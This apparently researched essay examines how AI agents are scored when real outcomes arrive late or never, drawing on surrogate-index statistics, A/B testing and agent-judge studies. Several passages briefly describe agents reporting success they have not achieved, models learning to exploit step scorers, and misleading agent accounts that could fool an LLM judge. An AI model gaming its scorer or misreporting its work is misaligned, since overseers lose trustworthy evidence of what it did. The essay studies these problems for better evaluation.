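# Scoring AI agents when the true outcome comes late or never

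## Tasks whose results come late or never

An AI agent is a language model working inside software, called a harness, that lets it act. The model chooses a step, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. One attempt at a task is called a run, and the full record of its messages, actions and tool results, in order, is its trajectory.

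The outcome is the result that the evaluator cares about. An agent can report an outcome it has not achieved. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of a booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic uses the word for the state of things when the run ends. That is enough for a booking, but for many other tasks the result that matters comes later. A repaired bug, for example, may stay repaired for a year or return in a month. The term therefore also has to include results that come after the run.

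Evaluators get quick answers most often in software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python project and then runs the project's own test suite on the agent's fix. The fix passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the others still do, so nobody has to judge it. But this method requires someone to have known in advance what a correct fix would do and to have written tests for it.

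Most agents in commercial use lack an automatic check on their work. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, concentrating on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They found that coding agents are a rare case because a compiler and a test suite can check their work. Another agent helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks, always in that order. No compiler can check a judgement of medical necessity, so the team learns of an error from its consequences, after the money has been spent or a patient has waited too long for approval.

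Human review is therefore the most common check. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% relied on human review, 52% had a language model grade the work and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers). Pan and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of evaluation also affects what firms build. Among respondents with deployed agents, 80% wanted higher productivity, which can be measured by timing the work, and only 12% wanted lower risk, which takes much longer to confirm. These percentages are rough because the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and their answers are a year old.

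### Delayed, censored, private or never observable

The insurance agent's outcome is delayed, so the evaluator has to act before it arrives. Delay is the mildest form of the problem, because anyone who keeps today's scores can compare them with the outcome later.

A censored outcome is one that an outside interruption cut off. Medical statisticians use the term for a patient who leaves a trial before the researchers know whether the treatment worked, and it also fits a run that hits a time or budget limit. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that write code to control robots, the agents had to end each attempt by calling a "done" command and stating whether they had succeeded. Three configurations called it in 72, 63 and 54 of 75 attempts. When a budget limit ended the attempt instead, the agent gave no verdict. Evaluators have no settled way to score such runs. For example, *Seer*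 (2026), which describes a research agent, leaves unanswered runs out of one training set but gives them zero in evaluation.

Sometimes the outcome is known, but not to the evaluator. A company that followed an agent's pricing advice can see how its revenue changed, but has good reason to keep the figure private. Such private outcomes are probably common, since 69% of the deployed systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues retrieved confidential or sensitive data. An evaluator with access to the outcomes could still check the proxy against them, so the obstacle is more about contracts and trust than measurement.

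Other outcomes arrive too late to be useful, or never. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, lists multi-decade forecasts and policy among the tasks for which outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. Waiting does not solve the problem for policy, because a government that picks one of two options never finds out what the other would have done. If an agent recommended the rejected option, there is no outcome to score it against. The best an evaluator can do is test the scoring method on similar tasks whose results do arrive, and hope that it also works on these.

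These situations can overlap, as when a drug company waits four years for a trial and then publishes nothing. In all of them, the evaluator falls back on a proxy, something measurable now that stands in for the outcome. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) openly uses proxies in a benchmark built from unsolved industrial and scientific problems. One task is to design the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapy. The designer wants a shell that reaches the right tissue in a living patient. No computer benchmark can observe that, so a natural substitute is a laboratory measurement of how well the shell packages its genetic cargo.

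### What three proxies would record about one task

Suppose a hospital group gives an agent thirty days to rewrite the forms its clinics send to insurers, so that insurers refuse fewer requests. The outcome is the refusal rate over the following year, which is not yet known on day thirty.

A process score rates how the agent worked. For the hospital, a grader would read the trajectory and check whether the agent read the old refusal letters before changing anything, tested its guesses about what insurers object to, and noticed and repaired its own mistakes. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a score of this kind on agents that write software tests. The grader gave marks from 1 to 5 for grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery, and the process score was the plain average. The paper paired this score with a sealed outcome, which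 the experimenters could compute but neither the agent nor the grader could see. Wang and colleagues used a more detailed process score, with 25 items under six headings and each item marked 0, 1 or 2.

Both projects use an LLM judge, a language model that marks a trajectory or finished product against written criteria. According to Anthropic's guide, such judges can handle open-ended work that fixed rules would misgrade, but they can give different marks to the same work and need calibration against human graders. Wang and colleagues have a second model argue for a different mark from the first model's, and a third arbitrate if the two still disagree. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, every interviewed team that used an LLM judge paired it with human review, for example by sending low-confidence cases to experts and spot-checking a random share of the rest. An LLM judge still assesses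 only the text, so if the agent's forms rest on a plausible but mistaken idea of what insurers want, a judge with the same mistaken idea will mark them highly.

A window-based progress measure estimates how far the agent advanced over a short recent stretch and leaves out the rest of the record. The monitor in *StopLoss* (2026), which stops runs that look likely to fail, uses the step count and the last three pairs of action and result. Its developers trained it on finished runs and labelled every window from a failed run as a reason to abort, even if the steps in that window were sensible. On day twelve of the hospital task, the measure would be low if the window held three failed attempts to log in to one insurer's website, but it would be high a day later if the window held forty revised forms. If the measure counts only visible changes, it would also be wrongly low on a day the agent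 spent reading refusal letters.

A termination label records how the run ended: the agent declared the task finished, gave up, or ran into a limit. The label is easy to collect, and on day thirty it might read "declared finished", but it doesn't show whether that declaration was justified. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested agents that see their surroundings only through a first-person camera, and scored the state of the world separately from the agent's closing report. A single pass-or-fail mark doesn't distinguish between an agent that reaches the goal and carries on without noticing and one that reports success without evidence. The hospital cannot compare the agent's report with the outcome on day thirty, because the outcome it cares about is a year away.

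### Ranking, calibration and use

People who call a proxy "good" may mean different things. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026), a pilot study that scored young companies from old descriptions, distinguishes three claims: the scores rank companies that later succeeded above those that later failed, the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and acting on the scores improves results.

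The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score. Suppose three runs received forecasts of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first succeeded. The success has the higher forecast in both pairs, so the AUC is 1. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

Probabilities need a different test. Forecasts are calibrated if they match how often runs succeed, so among many runs with a forecast of 0.8, about eight in ten should succeed. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. The three forecasts above score (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3, or 0.163. Changing them to 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 keeps the same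 order, so the AUC is still 1, but the Brier score rises to 0.571 because two failures were forecast as near-certain successes. Forecasting the overall success rate of one third for every run would score 0.222. Three runs are far too few to establish calibration.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, found the same kind of divergence with an LLM judge. The researchers took one run for each of 500 tasks and had the judge score it every ten steps. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100. Each run's final result was fixed, so the increase cannot reflect a rising success rate; the judge gave longer trajectories higher scores. Cross-entropy, another penalty for forecasts that are confident and wrong, rose from 0.755 to 3.514. The researchers concluded that the score can be used to compare candidate runs at the same step, but not to measure progress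 within a run.

Evidence is easiest to gather for the claim that process scores can rank trajectories. Across 409 trajectories with a numerical outcome score, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of +0.51 between process score and outcome score, ranging from +0.24 for virus-shell design to +0.65 for problems in training and running language models. The judge could not see the outcomes, which strengthens the result. But the pooled correlation mixes tasks with different scales, and some of the outcome scores are themselves proxies, so it is weaker support than it appears for trusting a process score when no outcome ever arrives.

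Usefulness is harder to show, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The hospital might run its agent three times and adopt the forms with the highest process score. If all three sets of forms would have cut refusals equally, the hospital gains nothing from this choice, even if the score ranked past runs perfectly. If the developers then alter the agent to raise its process score, they also need a reason to believe that refusals will fall. Statisticians have a demanding condition for this, called surrogacy, which requires the early measurements to capture a change's entire effect on the later outcome.

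Training depends on a proxy more than any other use does, because the model changes in whatever way raises its score. Developers have gone back and forth over whether to reward steps or results. In April 2022 Ought argued for supervising steps, because results are often unavailable and a system can learn to game any measure of them. That November Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school arithmetic. Wrong final answers were about equally common, at 23.5% with feedback on results and 22.3% with imitation of human solutions. However, the rate of faulty reasoning behind correct answers was 12.4% in the best model that learned directly from final answers and 3.8% in the best that learned from steps. In May 2023 Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used 800,000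 human labels on single steps to train a model that picks out correct solutions to harder problems. It picked a correct one for 78% of them and beat a model trained on results. They did not go on to train the problem-solver with it, and OpenAI cautioned in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that nobody knew how far the finding extended beyond mathematics. Rewarding results then came back into favour. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, described in a report of January 2025, on whether final answers were correct. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its developers had tried step rewards and dropped them because steps are hard to define and judge, and because models learn to exploit the scorer. Long agent runs have since revived interest in steps, because a single verdict on a hundred actions gives little indication of which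 ones mattered. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers on the problem up to July 2026, and holds that judges and step scorers remain proxies until someone calibrates them against what follows from a step.

Using step scores both to train and to evaluate an agent carries a further risk. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, that both sets of scores may rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like. If an assumption is wrong, the agent learns the error and then scores well for it. Developers can detect the error only by comparing the scores with the outcome or with a measure that does not share the assumption.

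## Early measurements as stand-ins for long-term results in online experiments

Online services routinely use early data in place of late outcomes. In an A/B test, a service shows a changed page or recommendation to a random group of users and compares them with a group that sees the original. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a study of industry practice by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026). A typical test lasts between three days and three months, but the firms care about results over quarters and years. The statistical methods they use to estimate long-term results from early data come from medicine.

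A trial of a cancer drug may take years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers also measure something that changes sooner, such as tumour size. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed calling such a measure a surrogate only if testing the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint, here survival, at all. This criterion is strict enough that a measure can predict the true endpoint well and still fail it.

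A heart trial published the same year is the standard warning against relying on an early measure. Among people who have survived a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats are a risk factor for sudden death, so suppressing them looked like a way to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (*Preliminary report*, 1989), researchers randomly assigned 1,727 patients to a drug or a placebo after a drug had suppressed their extra beats in an opening phase. After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The two drugs had multiplied the death rate by about 2.5, even though every patient in the comparison had improved on the early measure. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Seven years later, Fleming and DeMets (1996) published a review titled *Surrogate end points in clinical trials: are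 we being misled?*

### Surrogacy, comparability and the surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025, first circulated in 2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues worked out how to combine several early measures and what has to be true for the combination to work. Here, W is the treatment (1 for people who receive the change, 0 for those who do not), S is the set of early measurements, X is the set of background variables known beforehand, and Y is the outcome.

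Surrogacy is the condition that, within the experiment, the outcome is independent of the treatment given the early measurements and background variables, or W ⊥ Y | S, X. If it holds, and two people have the same background and early measurements but only one was treated, knowing which one was treated does not help to predict their later outcomes. The heart drugs violated the condition because they killed patients in some way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Smaller school classes may violate it too, if they raise later earnings partly through social skills that test scores miss.

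Comparability means that the long-term outcome Y has the same relationship to early measurements S and background X in the historical sample as in the new experiment. Formally, P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records which of the two samples a person belongs to. The historical sample must also include people whose early measurements and background resemble those of everyone in the experiment. Otherwise, the evaluator has to guess the relationship for some of them. Earlier work on surrogates relied on comparability without stating it.

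To build the index, an evaluator starts with historical records that contain S, X and Y, but need not show who received which treatment. The evaluator uses them to fit the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], which gives the expected outcome for each combination of early measurements and background. The evaluator then runs a randomised experiment on the new change, waits only until S is available, and uses the index to predict each participant's outcome. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction in the treated group minus the average prediction in the control group. If assignment is random and both surrogacy and comparability hold, this estimate equals the true average effect, apart from sampling error.

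Suppose the model is linear, and in the historical records one extra point in mathematics goes with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and one extra point in reading with a rate 0.6 percentage points higher. If an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the index gives an estimated effect on graduation of (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 2), or 3.2 percentage points. The weight on each test comes from the records rather than from anyone's judgment, but the estimate leaves out any benefit that reaches graduation through social skills.

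Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme of the 1980s that already had nine years of results. They treated one site, Riverside, as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, and used 13,725 people at three other sites as the historical sample. The Riverside programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The effect during the first six quarters was 11.7 points, but it then faded, so using it as the long-term estimate would have overstated the benefit. The index built from employment, earnings and welfare data for those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points, so the early period has to be long enough.

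The full records also allowed both conditions to be tested directly, which is impossible in ordinary use because nobody observes the treatment and the outcome for the same people. Surrogacy looked sound at six quarters, since knowing who had been in the programme changed the predicted employment rate by only 0.4 points, well within chance. Comparability failed, since the eventual employment rate of Riverside residents was 1.1 points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same early record and background, a gap three times its standard error. The index may have come close anyway because a gap that is equal for treated and untreated people cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

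That was partly luck, and the researchers calculated how much depended on the two conditions. If they dropped surrogacy, the effect estimated from six quarters of data could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points. If they dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Most of the index's apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that both conditions hold.

### The surrogate paradox

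An early measure can rise while the outcome it predicts falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) describes how this could happen at a streaming service. In an invented example of the mechanism, a service has loyal users, who almost never cancel, and wavering users, half of whom do. It makes a change that loyal users enjoy but that irritates wavering users.

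| Users | Share | Engagement before | Engagement after | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 80% | 10 | 12 | 98% | 98% |
| Wavering | 20% | 5 | 4 | 50% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 9.0 | 10.4 | 88.4% | 86.4% |

Average engagement after the change is (0.8 × 12) + (0.2 × 4), or 10.4, up from 9.0. Retention is (0.8 × 98) + (0.2 × 40), or 86.4%, down from 88.4%. In a service with a million subscribers, the change looks like a clear success in the first week but leads 20,000 more of them to leave.

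Using past data would make the mistake worse. Before the change, users with an engagement of 10 stayed 98% of the time and users with an engagement of 5 stayed 50% of the time. A straight line through those two points adds 9.6 percentage points of retention for each unit of engagement. It predicts that the 1.4 rise in engagement would increase retention by 13.4 points, which would take it above 100%. The prediction is wrong because loyalty raises both engagement and retention. Persuading loyal users to watch even more can add at most 2 points to their 98% retention rate.

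If the service knows beforehand which users are wavering, it can include that in the background variables and estimate the link within each group. The paradox then disappears, because no change for 80% of users and a ten-point fall for the other 20% make an average fall of two points. But the common cause is often hidden. Bibaut and colleagues give the example of free time, which makes people both watch more and keep their subscriptions, so an index built from ordinary records overstates the effect of extra viewing. Hung and Chen (2026) show in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that other signs of the hidden cause can sometimes correct for it. In job training, for example, test scores from before the course may indicate ability. If the treatment also affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the early measurements, their method cannot recover that effect.

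Past experiments offer another way to deal with hidden causes such as free time, because random assignment prevents them from influencing which users receive a change. An evaluator can therefore compare many old experiments to see whether the changes that raised engagement also raised retention. However, if one group happens to contain more active users, both its early and its late figures will be high, and the two effects will seem related even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to split each experiment's users at random and take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

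### Checks against later results

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the largest published check, and covers Netflix tests of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see. The tests contained 1,098 arms, meaning versions that Netflix compared with an unchanged control. For each arm, the researchers compared the decision Netflix would have made using an index and 14 days of data with the decision it would have made after measuring the effect over 63 days. The index used only daily values of the outcome, weighted by a linear model trained either on the same users before the test or on a similar test.

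Decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on day-63 results in about 95% of cases. If Netflix launched every arm with a statistically significant benefit, 79% of the arms launched using the index would also have been launched using day-63 results (the precision), and 65% of the arms launched using day-63 results would also have been launched using the index (the recall). None of the arms selected using the index was significantly harmful at day 63.

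The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Together, the three percentages imply that only about one arm in ten qualified for launch at day 63, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the day-63 decisions about 90% of the time. Of the roughly 100 arms that qualified, the index would have found 65 and missed 35, and it would also have recommended about 17 that did not qualify. The absence of harmful launches is more reassuring, though with only about 80 recommended launches, a harm rate of a few percent could have gone undetected.

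Even so, a firm may do better with the less accurate method. The researchers estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the launches that the index misses, but cutting each test from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. They assume that extra tests cost almost nothing, that new ideas are as good as the old ones, and that their benefits can be added together.

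Netflix also had an easy version of the problem. Its outcome was a 63-day average that included the first 14 days, so some agreement between the early and long-term results was guaranteed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) looked further ahead, using six months of data to predict 18 months of revenue at the *Boston Globe*. The aim was to decide which digital subscribers should get a discount to keep them from cancelling. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 people, out of a sample of about 45,000. The index used to predict revenue combined each subscriber's revenue over the first six months with the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website.

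After 18 months, the researchers compared two rules for choosing who gets a discount, one learned from the index and one learned from actual 18-month revenue. The index-based rule earned $8 less in actual revenue per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts. An index built from one month of data also failed, probably because the eight-week discount was still running and nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

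The result is encouraging, but the interval is too wide to show that the two rules are equally good. The task was also easier than measuring an effect, because deciding whether to give a subscriber a discount requires only the correct sign of the effect. The index can therefore be wrong about the effect's size for many people without changing any decisions.

In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) found that surrogacy and comparability were both violated in data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. One reason is that a permanent change to an app keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. The researchers therefore stopped making predictions for individual users and treated each past experiment as one data point. Their method picks the past experiments whose early effects most resemble the new experiment's, and learns from them how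 an effect in the first 20 days relates to the effect at day 55. This requires many completed long experiments.

### What the platforms have learned

Twenty-six experts from 15 online platforms and four universities met for a day to compare experience of this kind, and Sigerson and colleagues published the group's conclusions in August 2026. Most participants did not think that effects often change sign between the short and the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest early measure, which is the short-run effect on the metric the firm wants to raise in the long run. Managers also stop trusting a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved.

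Reversals do occur, most often when a platform changes the quality of its content, pushes hard for revenue or experiments with prices. When Facebook sent people only their more relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. Facebook also ran its ranking algorithm with fewer quality filters for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube's watch time fell by 0.5% in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but was up by the end of three months. In each case, a typical short test would have favoured the version that did worse in the long run.

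An early measurement can show the right direction for a long-term effect but the wrong size. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of extra advertising after one year could be more than double those at two months.

The evidence that reversals are rare is weaker than one might expect from the number of experiments. Platforms usually end a test early if the effect is very large in either direction, and they reserve their longest tests for the most important changes. They therefore have little long-run data on ordinary changes, and especially on bad ones. Some of the propositions also rest on the participants' private experience, with no public evidence. Their agreement is still informative, because they would have seen the failures.

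The experts also largely agreed that an index works only for the class of experiments it was built on. An index built on notification tests could be badly misleading for changes to the ranking algorithm, and it can go out of date as the notifications change. One participant described how a team can make an index unreliable by optimizing for it. Suppose that, in past tests, people active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-7 activity without giving anyone a reason to stay. An index is also less reliable for new products and radical redesigns. The experts' main advice was to run at least a few long experiments, because without them a firm cannot check its index.

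### Why a new agent is harder to predict than a new feature

The same method could in principle work for AI agents. The early measurement might be a process score or a software project's decision to merge an agent's code, and evaluators would build the index from past runs with known outcomes. Random assignment is easy, since an evaluator can give the old and new agents tasks from the same pool, but comparability is difficult to ensure.

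When Netflix changes a recommendation, the early and late data both come from subscribers with the same habits, tastes and free time as before, so the link between two weeks of viewing and two months of viewing has a good chance of holding. When a developer replaces an agent, however, the early data come from the new agent. The old records show which behaviors accompanied success in the old agent, and the new one may show those behaviors without succeeding.

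Yang and colleagues noticed a mild form of this problem among newspaper readers. If only dedicated subscribers read a certain section, then reading it predicts that a person will stay subscribed. A promotion that sends everyone else to it weakens the prediction. Something similar could happen with the hospital's form-writing agent. Perhaps the old agent read the insurers' refusal letters mainly on runs where it had understood the problem. If the developer instructs the new agent to read them every time, reading them would no longer indicate understanding.

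Suppose half of the old agent's runs earned a high process score, and 80% of those runs succeeded, compared with 30% of the rest. Its overall success rate was 55%. The new agent earns a high score on 90% of its runs, so the index predicts a success rate of (0.9 × 80%) + (0.1 × 30%), or 75%. But if the new agent often follows the right steps without solving the problem, perhaps only 55% of its high-scoring runs succeed. Its real success rate is then 52.5%, a drop of 2.5 points where the index predicted a gain of 20. Surrogacy also fails in a side-by-side test of the two agents, because two runs with the same score have different chances of success depending on which agent produced them.

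A new agent may also work in ways that the records don't cover. If the old agent always stopped within 100 steps and the new one runs for 400, the index has to extrapolate. If the developer changes the harness at the same time, a "step" may no longer mean the same thing.

Early measurements are much safer to rely on for some changes to an agent than for others. Sigerson and colleagues consider small adjustments to a chatbot's model or instructions similar to changes to a ranking algorithm, and rewording an instruction may well preserve the link between the process score and the long-term result. A new model trained to raise the process score is riskier, and closer to the case of the team with its weekly notifications.

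The DoorDash approach suggests that earlier replacements of one agent by another are better evidence than individual runs. An evaluator could check whether the replacements that raised the process score also raised later success. This requires many replacements with known outcomes, and Sigerson and colleagues found that even many online platforms have too few long experiments to build an index this way. An evaluator with too few replacements can still follow a random sample of the new agent's runs to their outcomes and check whether high-scoring runs still succeed as often as they used to.

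## Scoring an agent's work while the true test stays hidden

Testing a process score by whether the hospital's new forms reduce refusals takes a year. Experimenters can test one the same day with a sealed outcome, which they can see but the judge can't. The judge then scores the work much as it would if the outcome came late. Yan and colleagues used a sealed outcome in their study of agents that write software tests.

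### Tests for bugs that nobody has fixed

When a user reports a bug, a careful developer writes a regression test, a short program that fails while the bug is present and passes once someone has fixed it. The test stays in the project and fails again if the bug comes back. Yan and colleagues took 158 reported bugs from seven Python projects in SWE-bench Verified and gave agents the report and a copy of the project from before the fix. An agent could take up to 14 actions to list folders, read files, search, run a draft test and submit it.

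Anyone who receives such a test can run it on the faulty code, where it should fail. That failure is weak evidence, because a misspelled function name can also make a test fail. The sealed outcome therefore required three more runs, using material that neither the agent nor the judge had. The test had to pass with the project's real fix in place and pass again on an independent replay. It also had to keep failing when an unrelated change replaced the fix, because a test that passes after any change to the code is not detecting the bug.

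Three open models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough guide to its size) produced 1,255 trajectories. In 722 of them, the submitted test ran and failed as hoped. Another 186 tests ran without failing, 232 did not run, and 115 trajectories ended with no test. Of the 722 promising tests, only 208, or 28.8%, met the sealed outcome. Nearly all the others failed the first check because they did not pass with the real fix in place. The replay eliminated none and the unrelated change eliminated five. A developer who trusted the visible result would have accepted about five bad tests for every two good ones.

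### What a process score adds

A process score can correlate with success and still add no information for someone who already knows how the run ended and what it cost. Suppose short runs tend to succeed, and a judge gives short runs high marks. The marks predict success, but so does run length, which is easy to record. Psychologists have long had the same worry about new personality tests, so they ask how much a test improves on the predictions they could already make.

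Yan and colleagues apply this idea to agents and call the answer incremental value:

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

Here E is the sealed outcome, T is the visible result, C is resource use (the amount of text the model read and wrote, the time taken and the number of turns), and S is the process score. m is a measure of how well a forecast predicts E, in this case the AUC. To calculate it, the researchers fitted one statistical model with the process score and one without, using six of the projects, and tested both on the seventh. They repeated this with each project left out in turn, so a score counted only if its link to success also held in a project that wasn't used to fit the statistical model.

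The study compared five judges, all from the Qwen3 family of open models. Each judge gave every trajectory a process score based on the five marks described earlier.

| Judge | AUC of the score alone | AUC added to visible result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.642 | +0.014 | −0.011 to +0.050 |
| 8 billion | 0.676 | +0.020 | −0.014 to +0.060 |
| 14 billion | 0.665 | +0.023 | −0.006 to +0.065 |
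| 14 billion, reasoning before it marks | 0.700 | +0.018 | −0.012 to +0.057 |
| 32 billion | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.013 to +0.095 |

All five scores predicted the outcome better than guessing, but four of them did not detectably improve the prediction. The largest judge raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, which would mean ranking about 50 more pairs correctly out of every thousand pairs of one good test and one bad test.

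The four smaller judges may still have added a little. When the researchers planted artificial scores of known strength in the data, they reliably detected additions of 0.024 or more, so they could have missed smaller ones. A direct comparison on the same trajectories confirmed that the 32-billion-parameter judge added more than each of the others. The pattern also held in Google's Gemma family, where a judge with 27 billion parameters added 0.049 and judges with 4 and 12 billion added at most 0.003.

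The researchers then gave the forecast eight simple measures of the agent's behaviour, such as how many files it read, how many searches it made and whether it ever ran its own test.

| What the forecast already uses | AUC without the 32-billion judge | AUC with it | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 | +0.152 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | +0.050 |
| Visible result, cost and behaviour counts | 0.827 | 0.847 | +0.020 |

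The experiment does not show that counts can replace the judge. Adding the counts to the visible result and cost raised the AUC by only 0.001. Yan and colleagues conclude that counting recovers most of the information the judge provides, because the judge's contribution fell from 0.050 to 0.020 when the counts were included. But it fell because the forecast that used everything (0.847) did worse than the one that left the counts out (0.876). Perhaps the counts relate to success differently in each project, which made the forecast less accurate on a new one. Logging the counts is still good advice because they are free.

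Adding only cost measures, such as trajectory length and running time, raised the AUC from 0.668 to 0.826, slightly more than adding only the judge did (0.820). A team that scores trajectories without first checking these measures may be paying for a large model to produce information it could get from a log.

The gain from the judge's score, 0.050 on average, also differed widely between agents. It was 0.110 on trajectories from the 4-billion-parameter agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on those from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter agents, and neither of these smaller gains was distinguishable from zero. The visible result and cost predicted success least well for the weakest agent, which left more for the judge's score to add. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed, and so had the same visible result, 42.0% of those with an above-median process score met the sealed outcome, compared with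 17.2% of the rest.

All the agents and judges in the main analysis were small open models, far weaker than the best commercial models in late 2026. A stronger judge might add more than 0.050, or a stronger agent might reduce the amount a judge can add. The range of projects was also narrow. Two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the successful tests, and one project with 295 trajectories had only one success.

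Yan and colleagues tested whether the score helps with several practical decisions. If a developer discarded half the tests, a forecast based on the visible result and cost would keep 93.3% of the good ones, and adding the process score would raise that to 97.1%. Using the score to pick the best of several attempts at the same task, or to decide whether to retry, gained very little. That is discouraging for the hospital's plan to run its agent three times and adopt the forms with the highest score. The results suggest using process scores to decide which runs a person should look at first. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a tool for this that picks out the key decisions in a long run and links them to the evidence for an expert to read.

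### What the judge is told

Evaluators often give a judge more than the trajectory, such as the results of automatic checks or a correct solution, in the hope that it will mark more accurately. Yan and colleagues tested whether this helps by having the 32-billion-parameter judge mark the same trajectories again with different information.

Telling the judge the visible result raised the AUC of its score from 0.728 to 0.831, but most of that improvement is of no use to anyone who already has the result. A test that does not fail on the faulty code cannot meet the sealed outcome, so a judge that knows the result can mark down 533 of the 1,255 trajectories without reading them. Once the forecast included the visible result and cost, the judge added 0.056 when told the result, little more than the 0.050 it added when not told. If a company shows its judge the test results, the judge's reported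 success at predicting outcomes partly reflects those results.

The researchers expected the real fix to be the more dangerous thing to reveal, because a judge could use it to check whether the agent's test was aimed at the right fault. Revealing the fix raised the AUC by only 0.016, which could be due to chance. A judge of this size may not be able to use a fix.

Hiding the output of every tool also made no clear difference to the 32-billion-parameter judge, although the 14-billion-parameter judge did worse. Without the tool output, the judge had only the agent's own account of its work and the finished test. The larger judge may not have been relying on the tool output even when it was available, and an agent with a more misleading account could fool it.

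### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers often want to know which step caused a failure, as well as the score for the whole run. If an agent fails after sixty steps, they can then restart it from the faulty step or correct the tendency behind the error. Usually, a person or an LLM judge reads the trajectory and marks the first mistake.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check such marks. The researchers took a failed run, rebuilt the exact state of the software after a given step, and let the agent carry on from there many times. An agent's choices are partly random, so some continuations succeed and others fail, and the share that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. At the start of a run, this chance is the agent's normal success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it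 is zero. Suppose it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at step 6, then drifts down to zero by step 40. Step 6 accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 lost, or 80%. The researchers call the step with the largest drop the decisive step.

They did this for 47 failed runs by an open model with 27 billion parameters, using an average of 331 continuations per run. They chose tasks that the agent had solved in two to six out of eight attempts, so that success was possible but not certain. Four OpenAI models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, then looked for the first mistake in each run.

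The judges identified the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers. They marked an earlier step in 67 and a later one in 88. In 43 of those 88, the agent's chance of success was already negligible by the step they marked. In the remaining 26, they found no mistake, even though the run had failed. At 66% of the steps the judges marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall.

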